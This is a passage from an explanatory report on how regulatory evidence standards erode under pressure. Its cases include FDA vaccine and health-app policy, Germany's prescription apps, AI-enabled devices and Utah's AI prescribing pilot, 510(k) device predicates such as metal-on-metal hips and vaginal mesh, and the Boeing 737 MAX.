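On October 6 the FDA published the two-month rule without White House approval. The agency had to give background documents to an advisory committee that was due to meet, and it added an appendix summarizing the advice it had already given to companies, including the rule. Hahn told the White House that the documents were coming out but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows told Hahn that the White House had approved the guidance, while Trump called it "another political hit job".

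Pfizer applied on November 20. In its trial of about 43,000 people, 8 vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 on placebo. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented 95% of cases. On December 10 the FDA's outside advisers discussed the data in a public meeting streamed online, and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over.

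That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA would authorize the vaccine. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines immediately. According to press reports, Meadows told Hahn to resign if the authorization did not come that day. The FDA issued it that day, but it had already made the decision, so the threat can have sped up the authorization by hours at most. A week later the agency authorized Moderna's vaccine, which had prevented 94% of cases in a trial of about 30,000 people.

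### Why the vaccine standard held

The FDA told companies what it would require of a vaccine before anyone knew the trial results. An official who wanted a vaccine sooner would have had to ask the agency to lower a published threshold, and people could have seen who made that decision. The FDA had published no threshold for plasma, so officials could argue that whatever data they had was enough.

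Large randomized trials were also under way, so waiting would produce an answer within months. When the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and plasma, no large American trial was about to show whether they worked, so it was harder to justify a delay to the White House.

Who requested the authorization probably mattered too. The FDA addressed its hydroxychloroquine authorization to an official in its own parent department, HHS, and the request for plasma came from an assistant secretary there. No company needed to prove that either treatment worked in order to sell it. The vaccine makers had already paid for large trials or won government support for them, and each stood to lose if a rival's bad vaccine frightened the public away from all the vaccines.

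A vaccine also goes to hundreds of millions of healthy people, which is a good reason to require more evidence for it than for a treatment given to dying patients. The FDA might therefore have been stricter about vaccines even without the published thresholds or the pledge.

The vaccine results were so good that nobody knows whether the FDA would have held to its standard. If Pfizer's vaccine had prevented only 45% of cases, the FDA would have had to choose between holding to its threshold and giving the White House the vaccine it demanded. Holding to the threshold would not clearly have been right, because a vaccine that prevented 45% of cases might still have saved many lives.

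### Did waiting for the vaccine cost lives?

Critics of the FDA, including the economist Alex Tabarrok, argued that it moved too slowly even on the vaccines. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective, but it had to wait another eleven days to apply, until enough participants had reached two months of follow-up. The FDA then took three weeks to decide. Britain authorized the same vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States, when COVID-19 was killing around 2,000 Americans a day.

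The FDA could have acted sooner under the wording of the law. A vaccine that prevents more than 90% of cases clearly "may be effective", and by November 9 tens of thousands of people had received it without an obvious safety problem. As with the drug lag, the people harmed by the delay were hard to identify.

Each day of delay caused fewer than 2,000 deaths, because doses were scarce, each took about two weeks to give much protection, and Pfizer kept manufacturing during the review. An earlier decision would have sped up the first few million doses more than later ones. But those first doses went largely to health workers and nursing home residents, and the residents were among the people most likely to die.

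Hahn defended the wait by arguing that people would refuse a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed. This is plausible, given how many Americans distrusted the process that autumn, but nobody has measured how many people accepted the vaccine because of the two-month rule. The three-week review is harder to defend than the rule. Follow-up gave the FDA safety information it could not get any other way, whereas much of the review was checking existing data. British regulators had been reviewing Pfizer's data in batches since October, and the FDA could have saved time without lowering its standard by doing more of its checking during follow-up.

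## Why did health apps reach the public with so little evidence?

Health apps, like vaccines, go largely to people who are not seriously ill, but the FDA has asked most app makers for no evidence. American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so the maker's claims matter more than what the app does. An app that teaches breathing exercises is a device if its maker sells it as a treatment for an anxiety disorder, but the FDA usually won't regulate the same app if it is sold as a way to relax.

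In September 2013 the FDA said it would regulate apps that turned a phone into a medical device, such as a heart monitor, or that controlled an existing one. It said it did not intend to enforce its device requirements for many other apps, even some that met the legal definition of a device. These included apps that help people manage an illness without recommending a specific treatment. In January 2015 it proposed a similar policy for "general wellness" products, which it finalized in 2016. The policy covers low-risk products whose makers claim to support a healthy lifestyle. Makers can also claim that a product helps people, through healthy choices, to reduce their risk of some chronic diseases or live well with them, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026).

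Late in 2016 Congress removed some lifestyle software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA can end enforcement discretion by announcing a new policy, but it would need a new law to regulate this software.

The FDA had not been demanding evidence for such apps and announced its policies openly, so those policies did not erode evidence requirements at first. But the agency left most false claims to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising and usually acts after a product is on sale.

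### The Instant Blood Pressure app

In June 2014 the California company Aura Labs began selling an app called Instant Blood Pressure for $3.99 or $4.99. Users entered their sex, age, height and weight, placed a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone to their chest. According to the FTC, the company promised "No cuff required". Sales passed $600,000 in a year, according to Mack's *FTC settles suit with AuraLabs over blood pressure app*. At those prices, that is at least 120,000 copies.

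Aura claimed that its app was as accurate as a traditional blood pressure cuff. That is a medical claim, so enforcement discretion did not cover the app, but Aura sold it without FDA clearance.

In *Validation of the Instant Blood Pressure Smartphone App*, Plante and colleagues (2016) at Johns Hopkins University compared the app with a validated automatic cuff in 85 adults. The app's systolic readings were off by an average of 12 points, and tended to be too low in people with high blood pressure and too high in people with low blood pressure. It missed nearly four out of five people whose blood pressure was in the high range, some of whom could have skipped treatment because of a falsely reassuring reading. The study was tiny by the standards of drug testing, and Aura could have run one like it before launch.

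The app left the stores in the summer of 2015, before Aura had faced any enforced evidence requirement. In December 2016, two and a half years after the launch, the FTC announced a settlement with Aura and its founder, who had also given the app a five-star review without disclosing the connection. The order barred them from making such accuracy claims without "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to Inside Privacy's *Blood Pressure App Settles FTC Deception Charges*.

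The order also included a judgment of $595,945, about a year's sales, but the court suspended it because the company and its founder could not pay. Similar apps stayed on sale, some labeled as entertainment. According to Consumerist's *Pressing Your Phone Camera Against Your Finger Will Not Measure Your Blood* (2016), the FTC said that its resources were limited and that it had picked one of the top-grossing health apps. A small company could therefore reasonably expect the agency not to act against it.

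### Vetting companies instead of products

Software companies update their products constantly, while the FDA's device rules date from 1976. In 2017 the agency began testing a different approach in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, with nine companies including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines the plan. The FDA would appraise a company's "organizational excellence" and then decide whether its product needed review before sale. Any such review would be shorter. The FDA would also use data from real-world use to check that the product remained safe and effective.

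The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Many of the reasons it gave in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) were legal. It had limited the pilot to nine companies because an agency needs White House approval to collect the same information from ten or more. It could formally use the new approach only for novel devices, and any special requirements it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. It could not make participants provide more information than the law already required.

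Appraising companies also proved difficult in practice. FDA staff reviewed old applications again, using a summary of the company appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. Medium-length summaries left them with more questions than answers. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria, so the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The staff collected 250 possible measures of company performance, such as complaints, defects and security.

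The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviewing each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It had not yet determined which low-risk devices could safely skip review based on an appraisal alone. A company that writes reliable software and fixes defects quickly can still build an app on a mistaken medical idea.

Pre-Cert had a sensible aim. A lawyer told RAPS (*FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*) that the FDA wanted to understand a product's quality beyond what testing could show. The agency still wants Congress to let it combine company appraisals with shorter product reviews.

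### Mental health software in the pandemic

In April 2020 the FDA let companies sell software for treating psychiatric conditions such as depression and insomnia without clearance during the COVID-19 emergency, if it posed no undue risk. In-person care was hard to get, and the agency judged that the software could help people at home.

This waiver lasted more than three years, compared with seven weeks for the antibody test policy. After the emergency ended in May 2023, the FDA gave companies until November to apply for clearance and let them keep selling while it reviewed their applications. Big Health, which had sold an anxiety program called Daylight under the waiver, won clearance for a prescription version in 2024. The wellness policy weakened the effect of ending the waiver, because companies could stay on the market without new evidence by dropping their claims to treat a disorder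 and selling the software as a wellness product.

### Germany's prescription apps

Germany began letting doctors prescribe apps for illnesses such as depression, obesity and back pain in 2020, with public health insurers paying. Under a 2019 law, the federal drug and device agency, BfArM, reviews each app within three months for data protection, usability, technical quality and evidence that it benefits patients.

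An app in a low risk class can enter the list provisionally without proof of benefit. Its maker has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. If it doesn't, BfArM is supposed to remove the app. A 2024 law opened the scheme to higher-risk devices, but their makers must prove benefit before the devices are listed.

By the end of 2025 BfArM had listed 74 apps, according to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers.

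| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, now permanent | 34 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Removed without proof of benefit | 16 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished their provisional period, 34 (68%) were permanently listed, though one in five of these had their scope narrowed. The makers' association reports that every permanently listed app had a randomized controlled trial behind it (SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026)). That is much stronger evidence than most American apps have, but it is weaker than a blinded drug trial, because patients usually know whether they have the app and often rate their own symptoms.

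BfArM and the courts did not always enforce the deadline. The migraine prevention app sinCephalea entered the list in October 2022, and BfArM removed it 24 months later because the agency saw no proof of benefit. A court then ordered BfArM to relist it while the company's lawsuit continued. Insurers paid for the app for more than three years in all, at €690 each time, until a higher court's decision led to its removal in January 2026. The maker had entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, so insurers will probably never recover the more than €10 million they may be owed.

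Makers set their own prices for the first year, anywhere from €119 to €2,077. Once insurers negotiated, prices fell by about 59%, to an average of €227 per quarter. By the end of 2025, insurers had spent around €400 million on prescription apps, and nine makers had declared insolvency. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers paid €56 million above the later negotiated prices in the first year of listing, which they cannot reclaim, and another €63 million afterward, which makers are supposed to repay.

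Most of this spending was due to free pricing, not weak evidence. Insurers paid a little under €8 million in the first year for apps that BfArM later removed, or about 2% of all spending. They could also lose more than €25 million in repayments for removed apps. Even if they lose all of it, trying the apps that failed will have cost about 8% of spending. In return, Germany found out which apps had evidence of benefit and removed those that did not.

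Makers also marketed apps before they had the evidence. GKV-Spitzenverband found makers advertising "clinically confirmed efficacy" for apps that were still provisional. Some makers worked with telemedicine companies, so a patient could fill in a short questionnaire and get a certificate from a doctor who had never treated them. German law bans advertising prescription drugs to the public but allows advertising for these apps.

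Reforms so far have mostly changed how insurers pay. The 2024 law requires makers to measure how patients fare and ties part of the price to the results. Insurers and makers both dislike this rule, which they call bureaucracy that will teach them nothing. In April 2026 the government proposed discounts of at least 2% for apps with more than 3,000 prescriptions a year and at least 30% for those with more than 100,000. In SVDGV's *Stellungnahme des Spitzenverbands Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung e.V* (2026), the makers objected that prices would then depend on volume instead of proven benefit. Volume discounts and payment by results will take effect in 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026). Legislators are also considering a price cut that would grow with the share of users who quit in the first 28 days.

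GKV-Spitzenverband and the AOK group of insurers want to abolish provisional listing (AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026)). The industry association BVMed responds that the insurers' report is one-sided and should consider whether some requirements are too high or unclear. *Positionspapier zum Gesetzgebungsverfahren*, a lobbying paper, proposes keeping provisional listing but setting the price at the average already negotiated for comparable apps. This seems the better option because it would remove the reward for entering without evidence while still giving small companies some income to pay for a trial.

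### Looser American rules in 2026

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, for selling a "Blood Pressure Insights" feature without clearance. WHOOP had promised daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights, according to the National Law Review. On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued a new wellness policy that backed away from the position it took in that letter (Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*).

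Under the new policy, companies can sell, without FDA review, noninvasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose. The readings must serve only wellness purposes, pose no safety risk and not replace an FDA-authorized device (Cooley, *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance*, 2026). Aura's app would still break these rules, because Aura sold it as a substitute for a cuff. But a rival could now offer similar readings as wellness information.

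This change is closer to erosion than the policies of 2013 and 2015 were, because six months earlier the FDA had treated such a feature as needing clearance. The FDA made the change openly, but Cooley attributes it to a shift in the agency's view of what counts as low risk, not to new evidence that the readings are accurate. A wellness reading can falsely reassure a person with high blood pressure as easily as a medical one can.

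On the same day, the FDA loosened its policy on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors. Some of this software is exempt from the device rules if doctors can check the basis for its advice themselves. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The new version lets companies offer a single recommendation without review when only one option is medically appropriate. The more the software is a "black box" to doctors, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

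Makary, then head of the FDA, told Fox News "We're not going to outrun that lion" when discussing tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added that the agency had to "promote these products" while guarding against major safety concerns. An agency can reasonably decline a task it cannot do, but its limited capacity does not show that the tools' advice is reliable.

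In December 2025 the FDA also announced a pilot called TEMPO for digital devices that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. Selected companies can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect data on how the devices perform, which they report to the agency in return. The FDA planned to take up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas, and linked the pilot to a Medicare program that pays for improvements in patients' health.

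TEMPO resembles Germany's provisional listing, but the German scheme requires proof of benefit by a set date. Data from ordinary use can reveal malfunctions and inaccurate readings, but not whether patients improved because of the device.

### AI-enabled devices

Even software that goes through FDA review often has little clinical evidence behind it. Most makers of AI-enabled devices, such as programs that flag possible strokes on brain scans, win clearance by showing that the device is similar to an existing one, which often doesn't require a clinical trial. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 (about 4%) had been through a randomized trial.

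Some of the 226 makers may have submitted test results to the FDA without publishing them. Some of these devices also don't need a randomized trial. A company can measure how often a program spots a stroke by running it on stored scans whose diagnoses doctors already know. But such a test cannot show whether doctors who use the program treat patients better, or whether it works as well on a different hospital's scanners.

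*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorized devices had been the subject of 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation. This is consistent with testing catching faults, though companies that test less may also make worse products for other reasons.

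### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Nolla calls it the first in the United States to issue new prescriptions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Utah was already letting another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

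Human oversight loosens in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

The stages let the pilot start while evidence is still coming in, and they give the most protection to the patients who face the most uncertainty. However, the number of patients is small. If physicians found no harmful mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for drugs that can kill. A physician's review can catch an unsuitable prescription, but it doesn't show whether the patient's skin got better.

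### The case for asking no more of low-risk apps

Most health apps can do little harm. A step counter that is wrong by 10%, or a meditation app that does not reduce stress, wastes some of its user's time and perhaps a few dollars. If the FDA demanded a trial for each one, many companies would give up, and people would lose products they find useful.

Trials are also expensive compared with what an app earns. Aura took in about $600,000 in a year from one of the most popular health apps, and a trial of a few hundred people could have used up much of that. German makers can pay for randomized trials partly because insurers pay them hundreds of euros per patient. The FDA would struggle to review the apps anyway. IQVIA, a health data company, counted more than 350,000 of them in 2021, so reviewing even 1% would mean about 3,500 reviews. Makers can also change their apps at any time.

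These are good reasons not to require clinical trials for most apps, but they are weaker for apps that measure something about the body. Users can judge for themselves whether a meditation app relaxes them, but they cannot tell whether a blood pressure reading is right without a cuff to compare it with. Ratings and reviews do not solve this problem, because other users cannot tell either.

Checking such an app's accuracy also costs much less than testing whether it improves health. The Johns Hopkins researchers needed only 85 people to show that Instant Blood Pressure did not work. The FDA could leave lifestyle apps unregulated and still require companies whose apps display blood pressure or glucose readings to publish a similar accuracy test before launch.

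## What happens when a new product is judged against an existing one?

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach American hospitals because their makers show that they resemble a device already on sale. Most other devices that the FDA reviews reach the market the same way, and the Federal Aviation Administration has a similar process for aircraft. This avoids retesting products that have hardly changed. But each new product can become the standard for the next, so many small changes can add up to a difference that nobody has tested. A reviewer might easily miss a 5% drop in reliability, yet after seven such drops in a row, the product would be about 30% less reliable than the original.

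### The 510(k) route

In 1976 Congress gave the FDA the power to review medical devices before sale and divided them into three classes by risk. Class I includes toothbrushes, and Class II includes infusion pumps. Makers of high-risk Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires clinical data showing that the device is safe and effective. Makers of most other devices that need review only have to show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law.

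FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes how the agency compares a new device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The maker chooses the predicate and notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use, then compares their technology. If the technology differs, the FDA asks whether the difference raises new questions about safety or effectiveness. If there are no new questions, the maker must show, often with laboratory tests alone, that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA clears the device, other makers can use it as a predicate. A device that fails the comparison goes into Class III, and its maker must seek premarket approval or ask the FDA to put it in a lower class.

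The default is strict, since a device with no match stays off the market. But a match shows only that the new device is no worse than the old one, and many old devices went on sale before anyone had to show that they worked. The FDA's 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program* warned of a related danger, that devices with new risks would reach the market without adequate control if staff judged equivalence too broadly.

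In 1976 Congress also made a temporary exception that let types of high-risk device already on sale use the 510(k) route until the FDA required premarket approval for them. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for requiring those approvals. At the end of 2012 the exception still covered 19 types, including metal-on-metal hips (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*).

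### Metal-on-metal hips

Many artificial hips have a metal ball that moves against plastic. Makers revived all-metal joints in the 1990s, hoping they would wear more slowly and suit younger, more active patients. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of one such joint, the ASR, with the same metal cup. The ASR XL was a total hip replacement. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in 2005, and cleared larger cups for it in 2008, without a clinical study. The other version capped the top of the thighbone instead of replacing it. DePuy had no suitable existing device to compare it with, so it had to apply for premarket approval. The FDA refused in August 2009 because the safety data were inadequate.

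Two versions of the ASR hip implant provide something close to a direct test of the two routes. The FDA kept the version it examined on its own merits off the American market, while surgeons went on implanting the ASR XL, which the agency had only compared with other hips. British registry data later showed the ASR XL failing at even higher rates than the version the FDA had refused (Meier, 2012, *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request*).

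Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of the ASR XL hip implant through 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy had matched its surface, its all-metal joint and its large head to earlier devices, but no earlier device had combined all three. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) calls this a "split predicate". The ancestry went back to three hips from before 1976, all of which had long since left the market because surgeons had to replace them so often.

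National registries, which record how long implants last, exposed the problem. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) states that Australia's registry reported high failure rates for the ASR in 2007. DePuy withdrew the ASR there in 2009. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed the implant replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010. About 93,000 people had received one, roughly a third of them in the United States.

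Company records show that a few weeks after the FDA's refusal, executives decided to phase out both versions while selling the remaining stock. In Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System* (2012), DePuy's president called the decision to drop the American application "purely a business decision" and said the recall followed new data from the British registry. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered to settle about 8,000 American claims for an estimated $2.47 billion.

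The FDA later ordered makers of all-metal hips to study their failed implants. The more than 2,000 implants they examined had worn faster than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. The tests had been a misleading surrogate endpoint. In 2016, forty years after Congress made its temporary exception, the FDA ended it for these hips, and no metal-on-metal total hip now has FDA approval.

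### Vaginal mesh

Mersilene, a polyester mesh for repairing hernias, was on sale before 1976. In the 1990s Boston Scientific used it as the predicate for ProteGen, a sling for women with urinary incontinence. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. ProteGen left the market after many complications, including mesh that wore through the vaginal wall, but by then manufacturers had used it as a predicate for other products.

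In 2001 the FDA cleared the first mesh designed for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop against the vaginal wall. About 100 mesh products followed, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. Researchers found no clinical trial evidence predating clearance for 61 vaginal meshes whose clearances trace back to two earlier products, Mersilene and ProteGen. The first randomized trials appeared a median of five years after clearance.

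Those trials showed that mesh could help. In one, with 389 women, 61% of those who got mesh had a successful repair after a year, compared with 35% of those who had ordinary surgery. But mesh also caused more bleeding and bladder injuries. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* cites a 2016 review in which women with mesh were 2.4 times as likely to need another operation for a pelvic floor problem, and 8% needed one because the mesh had become exposed. Women could have weighed this trade-off before surgery if makers had run the trials first.

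The FDA issued warnings about vaginal mesh in 2008 and 2011, and in 2012 ordered makers to study their products. In two-thirds of cases the maker stopped selling the product instead. The FDA moved mesh for vaginal prolapse repair into Class III in 2016 and stopped its sale in 2019.

Other surgical meshes also descend from long chains of earlier products. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018), Zargar and Carr studied all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 whose predicates they could identify, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that companies had recalled for dangerous design or material flaws. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, and Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of them. They could not establish how many descendants shared their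 ancestors' flaws.

### Recalled predicates and reform

A maker can cite a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has removed it from the market. Companies usually recall devices voluntarily, so most recalled devices remain eligible. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices with a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices cleared on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched controls. Part of this gap may arise because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, but the gap is large enough to justify closer review of any application that cites a recalled predicate.

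The Institute of Medicine reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request. In 2011 it concluded that a judgment of substantial equivalence could not ensure a device's safety and effectiveness, and it recommended replacing the route. The FDA refused and has made narrower changes. A 2012 law let the agency move a type of device to premarket approval by order, without writing a new regulation. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the agency has barred 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012.

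In 2018 the FDA proposed steering device makers away from predicates more than ten years old. Later research gave little support to that idea. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, found that devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, while those whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Draft guidance from September 2023 fits these findings better, since it advises makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems, though it does not require them to.

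### The case for the 510(k) route

Defenders of the 510(k) route can point to recall rates. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that within nine years, companies had recalled 12.6% of devices cleared through 510(k) and 32.0% of those with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the most serious kind, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 cleared devices.

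These figures show that most cleared devices cause little trouble, but they don't show that comparing a device with an existing one works better than clinical testing. Devices with premarket approval include heart valves and other products whose failure can kill, and the FDA monitors them more closely. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault, which is harder when no one is collecting data on patients.

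The number of applications is a stronger argument for the 510(k) route. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA reviewed 13,199 applications for lower-risk devices through this route and 217 original applications for premarket approval. Sending everything through premarket approval would have required about 60 times as many full reviews, and patients would have waited years for slightly better versions of familiar products. AdvaMed (2021), the device industry's association, also notes that a maker can't use the route if new technology raises new questions of safety. The ASR XL hip implant shows that this limit depends heavily on who decides whether a question is new.

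Comparing a new device with an existing one is reasonable when its important qualities can be measured in a laboratory, such as the accuracy of a thermometer. It is a poor fit for permanent implants, which can take years to fail and require another operation to remove.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the FAA for each new design, but a company that modifies an existing design can apply to amend the old certificate instead. The FAA then applies its current safety rules mainly to the parts that change, and can accept older rules for the rest. It first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX, which it certified in March 2017, was the 12th derivative of the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

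Boeing came under pressure in December 2010, when its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. But in 2011 American Airlines, a longtime customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to fly the new version, the MAX, without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training.

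The MAX's larger engines sat farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some maneuvers. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like the older 737, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption and later let MCAS move the tail surface about four times as far. It also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

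The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of its checking. At Boeing, these employees approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf, but Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA left them much of the review of MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

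Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. On both flights, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots struggled to raise it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA let it return in November 2020 with redesigned software and mandatory simulator training for pilots.

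The House committee's Democratic staff blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

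Amending an old certificate is sometimes reasonable. Pilots make fewer errors in a cockpit they know, and the earlier 737s had a long service record. But that record was no evidence about MCAS, which the earlier 737s did not have.

### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without the pilots' command. The FAA must also approve each employee who does checks on its behalf at large manufacturers, and companies that interfere with these employees face fines.

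The act also gave makers two years to win approval for planes without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Two versions of the MAX were still waiting when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add safety features to the whole MAX fleet. The FAA certified the smaller version, the MAX 7, in August 2026, and the larger one, the MAX 10, in October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the second approval triggered the fleet-wide requirement. Congress lowered the requirement openly and got safety features in return, so this was more a bargain than an erosion of standards.

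In 2019 the FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished MAX matches its approved design. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. A month later, an expert group created by the 2020 act reported that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

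The FAA returned part of this authority in September 2025 and the rest in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review (Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). This gives Boeing more responsibility for checking how it builds planes, but not for deciding whether a new design is safe.

### Effects on the five parts of an evidence requirement

When a new product is judged against an existing one, there is no minimum amount of evidence it must have. The FDA could clear a hundred related surgical meshes without a clinical trial of any of them. Similarly, some AI companies' safety frameworks let them relax safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without those safeguards.

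Judging a new product against an existing one also changes the kind of evidence required, from results in use to similarity, so companies design products to resemble existing ones. Boeing added the MCAS software to the 737 MAX partly so that it would handle like its predecessor, and that software caused the crashes.

The missing evidence then arrives after launch, if at all. A company with accelerated approval for a drug must at least run a confirmatory trial. DePuy had no similar obligation for the ASR XL, and the warnings about it came from foreign registries.

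Delegation mainly changes who checks the product. There are practical reasons to delegate, since Boeing's engineers know their planes better than government inspectors can, and the FAA could not easily hire enough experts to replace them. But delegation depends on employees being able to report problems with their employer's product without harming their careers.

Both practices also weaken the consequences of missing evidence. A maker needs a predicate to sell its device, but faces no consequence if nobody ever tested that predicate. Under delegation, the regulator may not know what evidence is missing. Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the 2012 simulator test, but none of them told the agency.

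## Why do standards fall under pressure, and why do they seldom recover?

Boeing pays the employees who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Drug companies fund their reviewers less directly. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they pay the FDA a fee when they apply to sell a new drug. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and promises in return to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For others it was twelve months at first, and ten after 1997.

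### Deadlines

The fees made reviews much faster. In 1992 a review took more than 29 months on average, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval time is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. A deadline limits how long reviewers can spend looking for problems, even though it does not lower the evidence requirement on paper.

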